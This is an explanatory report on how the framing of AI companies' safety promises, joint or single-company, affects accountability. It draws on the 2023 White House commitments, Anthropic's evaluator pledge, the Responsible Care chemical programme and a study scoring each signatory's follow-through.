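# Joint and single-company AI safety promises and their effect on accountability

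## Who is bound by a safety promise, and what accountability requires

An AI safety promise is an AI company's public commitment to do, or not do, something so that its systems cause less harm. The highest-stakes promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Fortune (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them.

Companies make these promises in two main ways. Several companies sign an accord, declaration or open letter together, often with a government as host, or one company publishes a policy or announcement of its own. A typical single-company document is the safety framework, a policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger.

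In 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted safeguards brokered by the White House. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they "commit to internal and external security testing of their AI systems" before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. Three years later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. (An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of a developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices.) Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then made a commitment for that company alone: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

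An outsider knows to ask Anthropic whether evaluators are working inside the company and whether they can see what employees see. If the answer to either question is no, Anthropic has not kept its promise. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who could contradict the claim if it is false.

The 2023 line is less clear about who is bound. If six of the seven companies brought in independent experts before every release and one never did, most readers would say the seventh had broken its promise, and that is probably the fairest reading. But the company could answer that "the companies" together did arrange external testing, and that the sentence sets no amount for each. It is also unclear who would challenge that answer. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the deal at the time, noted that some of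 the commitments called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Four kinds of commitment

A *collective commitment* is a promise made in the name of a group ("the industry", "we as a field"), so nobody can show that any single member broke it. An *individual commitment* is a promise by one named company about its own conduct.

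A *parallel commitment* falls between the two. Its signatories share one text, but each takes on the same duty separately. It is easy to mistake for a collective commitment because all the signatures are on one page. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), yet one of its steps is a committee within each company's own board (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anyone can check each of the six boards separately for that committee.

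A *conditional commitment* applies only if something else happens, for example if competitors do the same. It can also be individual, parallel or collective. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and if the systems for verifying it existed. The wording "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than to a promise. Until both conditions hold, Anthropic can continue without breaking its word. If every developer made the same commitment, all of them could keep it forever without any of them slowing down. The article acknowledges that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that these details are missing. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the duty to slow down or pause has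 begun.

### Two readings of "we"

Much of the uncertainty about who is bound comes from the word "we." Amodei's September essay contains the line "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." If "we" means Anthropic, this is an individual commitment, and readers could judge the company's next few releases by it. If it means frontier developers in general, no particular company has promised anything. The plan that follows suggests the broader meaning, since Amodei assigns limits on the rate of progress to a step that needs industry-wide coordination. Someone who read only the bold text could easily take the line as a commitment by Anthropic alone.

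In *What 'We'?* (2015), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith examined the same ambiguity in claims about climate change and poverty, such as that "we" must mobilise or that humanity owes something to the poor. Such a claim can mean that every member of the group has a duty, or that the group itself does.

Lawford-Smith accepts the every-member reading in two sorts of case. In the first, the good comes about only if everybody contributes. For example, a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, so "the customers should not complain" means that each customer should not. In the second, every contribution does some good whatever the others do, as with donations for mosquito nets. Outside these cases the reading fails. Three friends come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three push, but two of them dislike the driver and walk off. The third has no duty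 to push alone, which would do nothing. At most, the third has a duty to push if the others do.

The group reading has a different problem, because a duty makes sense only for something that can carry it out. On Lawford-Smith's account, a group can act only if somebody sets common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people let these guide their own decisions, and somebody hands out the roles. A company easily meets these conditions, but "the AI industry" does not, because it is a set of rivals with no common body to distribute tasks. Lawford-Smith was writing about moral obligations, not corporate promises, but the same reasoning applies. If the industry cannot act as a unit, nobody can keep a promise made in its name. Some philosophers would disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, nearly everyone who writes on the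 subject agrees that collective responsibility makes sense as the sum of what members bear, but they disagree sharply over whether a group can bear any responsibility beyond its members' contributions. The sum is the useful part for somebody trying to find out which company skipped its tests, since it is made up of each member's share.

How to read "we" in a promise also depends on what is promised. Testing one's own models before release is like the mosquito nets. Each company that does it makes the world a bit safer regardless of what its rivals do, so "we will test" naturally means "each of us will test". Slowing down is more like pushing the car. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mostly change who the front-runner is. The analogy is loose, since a lone pause still achieves something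 while one person pushing the car achieves nothing. But it does show why companies can have a good reason to make some promises jointly. There are also worse reasons, such as free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing.

A joint signature does not settle what each signer owes, a problem contract lawyers have long faced. UNIDROIT's *Plurality of Obligors and of Obligees*, a chapter from a set of model principles for international commercial contracts, uses the example of three companies that borrow money together from a bank. Each company may owe the whole loan, so that the bank can collect all of it from any one of them, or each may owe only its share. More rarely, several parties owe something they can deliver only together, like musicians who have agreed to perform a string quartet. The loan contract in the example does not specify how each company is bound,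 so under the principles' default each owes the whole loan. Williston's *When Obligors Are Bound Jointly* gives a different default from the common law: two or more people who promise together take on a joint duty unless they state otherwise. The same signatures can therefore create different duties, depending on which default applies.

Voluntary AI accords have no default rule for how signatories share an obligation. A parallel commitment is closest to a loan that borrowers owe in separate shares, except that each signatory owes the whole task for its own models, not a share of it. Drafters who want that result have to write that "each" signatory is bound.

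### Accountability needs somebody who can ask

Accountability requires knowing who has to act and having someone who can ask whether they did. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

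Bovens thinks this last element belongs in the definition because the *possibility* of sanctions separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not be a legal one. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries get results even though they cannot punish anybody. Having to answer in front of television cameras counts as a consequence, as does an audit office exposing waste and leaving parliament to apply the pressure.

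Voluntary promises can pass this test. Bovens allows that the actor's obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. Publication alone fails the test, because transparency gives a forum material but does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise it. Amodei comes close to conceding this in the September essay. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights a passage where Amodei says that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which describe its models and their dangers, run to hundreds of pages, but admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei uses this admission to argue for embedded evaluators, who would be closer to a forum than a published report is because they could ask questions and report what they found. They could do both, however, without the company facing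 any consequences.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders often cannot tell which official contributed what to an agency's conduct. One solution is to hold the agency itself to account as a legal person. The same approach works for a single AI company, but not for a group of companies in an accord, because the signatories usually form no legal body that anyone could summon. One could instead hold any member answerable for the whole group, but Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern legal and moral intuitions, since it ignores large differences in what each member did. The remaining option is to judge each member by its own contribution, but the forum would need to know what each member was obliged to do, which a collective commitment does not specify.

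### Five questions to put to a promise

Bovens sorts accountability arrangements by asking who gives account, to whom, about what and why. For a voluntary promise the "why" is mostly settled, since the company volunteered. Two other things need adding. Accountability in this sense looks backward, so there must be a moment after which one may fairly ask for an account, and there must be some possible consequence. That leaves five questions:

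1. **Who, by name, has to act?** "The industry" is no answer. "Each signatory" is, provided that the list of signatories is public.
2. **What act did they promise?** An outsider can look for an external test. Nobody can look for "taking safety seriously".
3. **By when?** Without a date, a company that has done nothing can always reply that the work is under way.
4. **Who can check?** The checker needs access and the freedom to report, which the general public rarely has.
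5. **What follows a failure?** A fine would count, and so would a published finding against the company. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", which leaves the consequence to reputation.

Anthropic's evaluator promise clearly answers the first four questions, but its wording doesn't answer the fifth. The 2023 line on testing specifies an act and a time (before release), but it is weak on the other questions. The questions are meant to make it possible to establish *follow-through*, meaning that the company did what it promised and that outsiders can check the evidence for it.

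### Wording and the features that travel with it

In the strict sense, framing means whether the subject of a promise is one company or a group, so only the question of who has to act concerns framing. The other four questions concern precision, deadlines, monitoring and legal force, which often accompany an individual framing but are not part of it.

Scholars of international agreements routinely separate these features. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, divides legalization into obligation (the rules legally bind the parties), precision (the rules state unambiguously what conduct they require, authorize or prohibit) and delegation (third parties receive authority under the rules). An agreement can be strong in one and weak in another, and so can an AI promise. A single company can publish a vague, undated promise, while a whole industry could in principle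 agree that a named auditor will publish test results on March 1.

It is hard to tell whether framing caused an outcome when the promises also differ in other ways. Suppose Anthropic keeps its evaluators for years, and several of the 2023 signatories turn out to have skipped external testing. Anthropic's promise naming only one company could explain the difference, but so could its start date, its specific act or its built-in checkers.

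Joint and single-company promises are even harder to compare because companies choose which kind to make. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states, firms and activists choose among harder and softer arrangements for their own reasons and often prefer the softer ones. A company that already means to do something, or has half done it, risks little by promising it alone, while a company with doubts may prefer a joint promise, which leaves it less exposed. The company's intention would then explain both the wording and the follow-through, and the wording might have no effect. Differences in follow-through can also come from what is promised, since companies can promise alone what they can do alone, and those things may be easier to do.

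Single-company promises are easier to check than collective ones, so their failures are easier to find. A collective commitment may have no known breaches only because nobody could ever show one. Counting known broken promises would therefore make single-company promises look worse than they are, while counting demonstrated successes would make them look better, because a company that quietly did its part under a collective commitment may get no credit for it.

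When several companies sign the same text, its wording cannot explain why one of them acts on it and another does not. A better comparison is a company that turns a duty it had accepted for itself into a recommendation for the whole industry, because the company and the act stay the same while the party expected to act changes. This is about as close to a clean test of the wording's effect as real cases come. But the company presumably had a reason for the change, and that reason may explain its later conduct better than the new wording does.

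## Why companies promise jointly, and how responsibility gets diluted

Companies have a respectable reason for wanting their rivals to join a safety promise, because safety takes time and money. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its competitors three months to win customers with theirs. If the competitors skip the tests, the careful company falls behind and the untested models are on the market anyway. Anthropic makes roughly this argument about pausing alone. Under a joint promise, all the companies are supposed to accept the delay and expense at the same time.

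### Six companies and one safeguard

Suppose that each of six companies can adopt a safeguard, such as a thorough outside test before every release. A company that adopts it loses 3 units of value, counting money, delay and market share together. Each adoption also gives all six companies, including the adopter, a benefit of 1 unit each, because an accident at any of them would frighten every company's customers and bring hasty regulation on all six. These numbers are illustrative and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured the real values for AI companies.

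A company that adopts alone gives up 3, gets back 1 and ends up at −2. If all six adopt, each gives up 3, gets back 6 and ends up at 3. Every company prefers that to the 0 it gets when nobody adopts, but none can bring it about by going first, which is a good reason to promise jointly.

After signing, a company can gain by breaking its promise. If five companies adopt and the sixth quietly does not, the sixth gets 5 while contributing nothing, compared with the 3 it would have had by keeping its word.

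| Other companies adopting | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

In every row, a company gains 2 by defecting. It saves 3 by skipping the safeguard and gives up only the 1 it would have received from its own adoption. The other five companies lose 1 each, so the six together are worse off by 3. This is free riding, and it doesn't require malice or confusion. The defector may believe that the safeguard is a good idea and hope that the others keep it.

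Signing a joint text changes none of these numbers. It can matter only by changing what happens to a company that breaks it.

### When the signatories share the blame

Now suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability 0.5, and that a detected breach causes a reputational loss of 12. If outsiders can name the company that broke the promise, that company expects to lose 6 by defecting, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it complies. If they can say only that "the signatories" fell short, and the six share the blame equally, the company that broke the promise loses only 2 if the breach is detected. Its expected loss is then 1, less than the gain of 2, so it defects.

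Better detection would not fix the second case, because even if outsiders caught every breach, the company that broke the promise would bear only 2 of the blame, which just cancels its gain. A named company complies whenever the chance of detection is above one in six. With only two companies sharing the blame, each would expect to lose 3 from a breach and would comply, while three would be indifferent.

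This result depends heavily on the assumption that blame divides when responsibility is shared. Some psychology research supports that assumption. The introduction to *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* cites findings that teams break rules more often than individuals do, and that people find it harder to punish a group than a person for violating a social norm. But a scandal can also spread to other companies without doing less damage to each. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails.

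If every signatory loses the full 12 in a scandal, a lone breaker again expects to lose 6, so each company complies as long as the others do. But suppose the scandal can break only once and two companies are already cheating. The chance of a scandal is then 75%, and a third cheat raises it to 87.5%. This adds 1.5 to the third company's expected loss, less than the 2 it gains by cheating. So an accord with fully shared disgrace can hold while everyone expects it to, but it can collapse once two members stop complying.

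The six companies are also identical, unlike real ones. A very prominent company might gain 4 from its own safeguard, because its name is the one people associate with the industry. It would then adopt the safeguard regardless of what the others did. The economist Mancur Olson similarly argued that a few members of a group may value a common good enough to bear more than their share of its cost.

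Finally, the example has only one round, while AI companies release models repeatedly. If the other five would drop the safeguard for good after one company cheats, the cheating company gets 5 once and then nothing, instead of 3 every round. Cheating is then the better choice only if the company values the next round at less than 40% of the present one. But the others have to notice the cheating first, and their punishment would remove the safeguard that the agreement was meant to secure.

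### What bystanders do

*Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when sharing a duty within a group weakens each member's sense of duty or share of blame. The sums above cover only the blame. The best-known evidence on the sense of duty comes from an experiment at New York University, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students sat alone in small rooms, expecting to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so no student could hear how the others were reacting. Each heard a speaker mention being prone to seizures and, on the speaker's next turn, begin to stammer, choke and beg for help.

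All the voices except the real student's were tape recordings. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. The average response time rose from 52 seconds with no other listeners to 166 seconds with four. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

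The students who stayed put were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought bystanders might hold back because the duty to help and the blame for not helping are spread over all the onlookers, and because each onlooker can suppose that somebody else has already acted. The students said that the presence of others had not affected them.

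The victim's chance of getting help fell much less than each bystander's chance of giving it. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single bystander. Help would come more slowly from the five, though. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone bystander would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, and a group of five never.

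Later research supports the effect on individuals but suggests it is smaller and more conditional. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped about a third of a standard deviation less when others were present (an overall effect of −0.35). The effect was weaker in emergencies perceived as dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another.

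Street camera footage is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and the odds that someone would step in rose by a factor of about 1.1 with each additional bystander. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened.

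This does not refute the 1968 experiment, though it is sometimes taken to. Philpot and colleagues state that they did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone. Someone in a crowd may help even when many others hold back. They also counted even a calming gesture as help, and the cameras covered city centres and nightlife areas, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

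Little of this carries over from people to companies. The students had a couple of minutes, could not confer and had no earlier promise to keep, whereas a company has months, a legal department and a fair idea of what its rivals publish. It also chose to join its group. And because its conduct results from budgets and meetings, it may have no single sense of duty that the presence of others could weaken.

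The task is also different, so the reassuring half of the evidence is hard to apply. A seizure victim needs only one helper, but a promise that every company will test its own models requires all of them to act, because one company's tests don't cover a rival's models. If six companies each had a 31% chance of testing, at least one would very probably test, but on average about four would not. The point about blame still applies, as it does to anyone who cares about reputation, and so to some extent does the temptation to assume that others are handling the problem.

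### Many hands

The "problem of many hands" that Bovens raised about agencies goes back to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson argued that when many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson's answer was to judge each official's own contribution instead of blaming whoever is at the top. On this view, ignorance or compulsion may excuse what an official did, but an official does not escape responsibility merely because many others took part or because somebody else would have done the same.

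In an accord, this problem can arise even when nobody is free riding. Suppose six companies promise to warn one another about dangerous capabilities in their models. Testers at one company see something odd and judge it minor. A second company hears a rumour and assumes the first will report it. A third runs the shared mailbox, which nobody reads over a holiday. Then someone misuses the capability. All three companies contributed to the failure, though all may have been sincere, and it is hard to say which of them broke the promise. If the accord had required each company to report any such result within five days, an investigator would at least know to start by asking the first company when its testers saw the result.

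### Responsible Care, a joint pledge with data

The American chemical industry maintained a joint pledge long enough for researchers to measure its effects. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between one chemical company and the industry as a whole. The share of people who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could restore the industry's reputation alone, so in 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

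*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the members' commitments as ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year, members graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

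This was formally a parallel commitment, since each member adopted the codes for itself, but an outsider could hardly have shown that any member was in breach. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tried to check one part of it. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Of these facilities, 58% responded, and only 17% of those that responded answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

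King and Lenox could go further because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they have joined a programme. They used records from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members in any year after the programme began. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

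Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes was about 0.4. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during this time, but after 1990 the non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rose by less than 2.

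King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Companies that would otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways would have looked alike, so poor performers could hide behind their membership. In this less flattering version of the shared-blame sum, some companies join *because* the group dilutes blame.

The finding has weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledged. Their statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. When the researchers compared companies with themselves over time, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme failed to speed up its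 members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help or deflect criticism, which makes the programme look worse than it is, while a company that was going to clean up anyway makes it look better. To address this, they predicted membership partly from the characteristics of a company's *other* plants. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the programme without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

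That working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable non-members. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and some of its analyses gave increases of 7–9%. The version published in 2013 had a larger sample and a larger estimated effect. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate changed too much between versions to treat the exact figure as settled, but neither version found that joining reduced pollution on average.

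The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. This is the best evidence that a joint pledge without penalties can work. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In terms of the six-company example, a safeguard that returns more than 3 to its adopter needs no enforcement, and a programme that spreads good practice may be enough.

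However, the benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the effect was confined to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

By then the programme was changing. When Lenox presented further results in 2002, the programme's defenders replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent outsider and renew the certification every three years. This should have been a good test of whether independent checking was what the programme had lacked.

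*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change to third-party certification, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

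A null result does not prove that certification did nothing. Certification may have come too late to show much effect, since the association had recognised by 2002 that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements, according to Li and colleagues. But the simplest explanation may be that certifiers examined management practices, and a company can have an excellent system for managing its waste and still produce just as much of it. For AI companies, the equivalent would be an auditor who confirms that a testing procedure exists without asking what the tests found or whether the company released the model anyway.

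The American nuclear industry's joint programme had the backing of a government regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They add that the group was smaller than the chemical association and that regulation had reduced competition among its members, so the regulator may not be the only reason the programme worked. King later argued more generally, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

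### What rivals may lawfully agree

The chemical association's lenient enforcement had a legal explanation as well as a political one. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict how far industry members can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement. Those rules exist to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and a safety accord can look like such an agreement from the outside.

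In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar rule. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose ethics code forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the court held that the alleged dangers of competition could not justify restraining it.

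The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for testing models leaves each company free to decide what to sell and when, and courts generally weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay releases, or to cap the computing power used for new models, is much closer to a cartel's agreement to limit output. Enforcing a promise can also be risky. If five companies jointly refuse to do business with the sixth because it skipped its tests, the sixth may call this an illegal boycott. The six companies in the example might therefore be free to make their promise but have no safe way to punish a company that breaks it.

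Companies can reduce the legal risk of agreeing on safeguards with competitors. American law generally protects rivals that jointly ask the government for a rule, and once a law requires the safeguard, each company is obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors. A company that promises on its own to test its models needs no agreement with anyone, so the rules against collusion barely apply. A company that never wanted a binding agreement can also use competition law as an excuse, blaming its lawyers for the vague wording, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the legal risk was real.

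## The 2023 White House commitments: one text, scored company by company

Researchers could test Responsible Care because American factories had to report their toxic emissions. No comparable record exists for the safety promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, so outsiders have had to rely on what each company chose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment. It applies the same 30 yes-or-no questions to the public documents of all 16 signatories.

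The first seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

### What each company promised

The line in which "the companies" commit to testing comes from a press announcement. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), more clearly assigns most duties to "companies making this commitment". The testing duty applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", so a company cannot meet it by pointing to a rival's tests. Most of the text is therefore a parallel commitment, though some parts depend on other companies and others are too vague to check.

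Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails or how people could misuse it. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Commitment | What each company has to do | What is shared or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, with help from independent experts | How much testing is enough |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards | The sharing itself needs other companies, and signatories only "work toward" it |
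| 3. Weight security | Store unreleased weights securely, limit staff access and watch for insider threats | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme | Which flaws the programme must cover |
| 5. Marking AI content | Build watermarks or origin records for audio and images, and a tool to recognise them | A common technical framework needs the rest of the industry |
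| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model | Which dangerous-capability results are responsible to publish |
| 7. Research on societal risks | "Generally" empower safety teams, advance privacy and protect children | Nearly everything |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support research and education | How much support, for what and by when |

The second and fifth commitments include actions that no company can carry out alone. A company can join a forum by itself, but it cannot exchange information there unless other members take part. Under the seventh commitment, each company could protect children without help, but the text does not specify what it would have to do.

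The July version also had a loophole. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed behind the frontier could keep releasing models without triggering those duties. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House changed the threshold for the September signatories to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced. That makes more sense for a group including Adobe and Salesforce, but it means the two groups signed slightly different promises.

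The text is weaker on the remaining questions. The companies made their commitments "immediately", but had no deadline for showing what they had done. Only the sixth commitment requires them to publish evidence. The White House appointed nobody to monitor the rest, and a company that did nothing faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

### One promise, from wording to score

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only evidence gathered by December 31, 2024, and left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

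The signatories promised, for example, to limit access to unreleased weights "to those whose job function requires it". To meet the corresponding indicator, one of three on weight security, a company had to restrict access to authorised staff who needed it for their role. The restriction had to apply specifically to the weights, so controls on data or code did not count.

In a longer version of the study, Wang and colleagues give their reasons for each score. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Microsoft passed for its access controls on AI technology and its logging of access requests. Anthropic failed because its policy discussed access management without specifying that this covered weights. Cohere's limits covered access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection's covered access to data and code,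 so both also failed.

Google passed because it limits access to necessary personnel for business purposes. But that reason isn't specific to weights, so Google's pass is hard to reconcile with Cohere's fail. Such judgements matter among the top scorers, because one indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, exactly the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI if it had included one clear sentence about who could access its weights.

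Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on 50%. The researchers name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements. Two careful readers with a written rubric differed on almost a quarter of the scores, so a company and its critics will differ on more.

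The rubric is also stricter than the promise in places. The fourth commitment lets companies choose between creating a bounty or prize and adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Google had extended its existing programme to cover attacks on generative AI, which was arguably all the text required, but it got only one point out of two. The average score on this commitment was 34.4%. It would have been 50% if either option had earned full marks, because half the companies had done at least one of the two.

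### The scores

The study's average score is 54% in the abstract of the published version, from the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 53.3% in that version's results section, and 52% in the longer version. The company scores below are from the published version, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The last column shows which companies belonged at the end of 2024 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI.

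| Company | Signed | Score | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | No |
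| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | No |

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. No company got full marks, and only Anthropic had indicated that it ran a programme to detect insider threats.

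The results section of the published version gives 22.9% for the same commitment, and Palantir probably accounts for the difference. In the longer version, Palantir receives all three security points by default in its individual table, because it does not appear to train frontier models, but zero in the summary table. Adding those three points raises the figure from 17% to 22.9%. Both figures are low, and the list of companies that scored zero is consistent with the lower one.

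The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images received all four points automatically. Inflection received four of its 11 total points this way, and without those four indicators its score would fall from 37% to 27%. Among the eight companies whose models did produce audio or images, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. Many of them were following a standard that the industry had developed together, so the shared effort seems to have helped.

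All 16 companies received a passing score for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a passing score for sharing information with the government, based on agreements that gave the institute access to their models. No company received a passing score for helping citizens understand AI.

### Does a low score mean a broken promise?

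Only the sixth commitment required publication, so a zero on any of the others does not show a breach. A company could guard its model weights well and still score zero because it disclosed nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept this. They also accept that a company may stay silent for security reasons, or may have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government.

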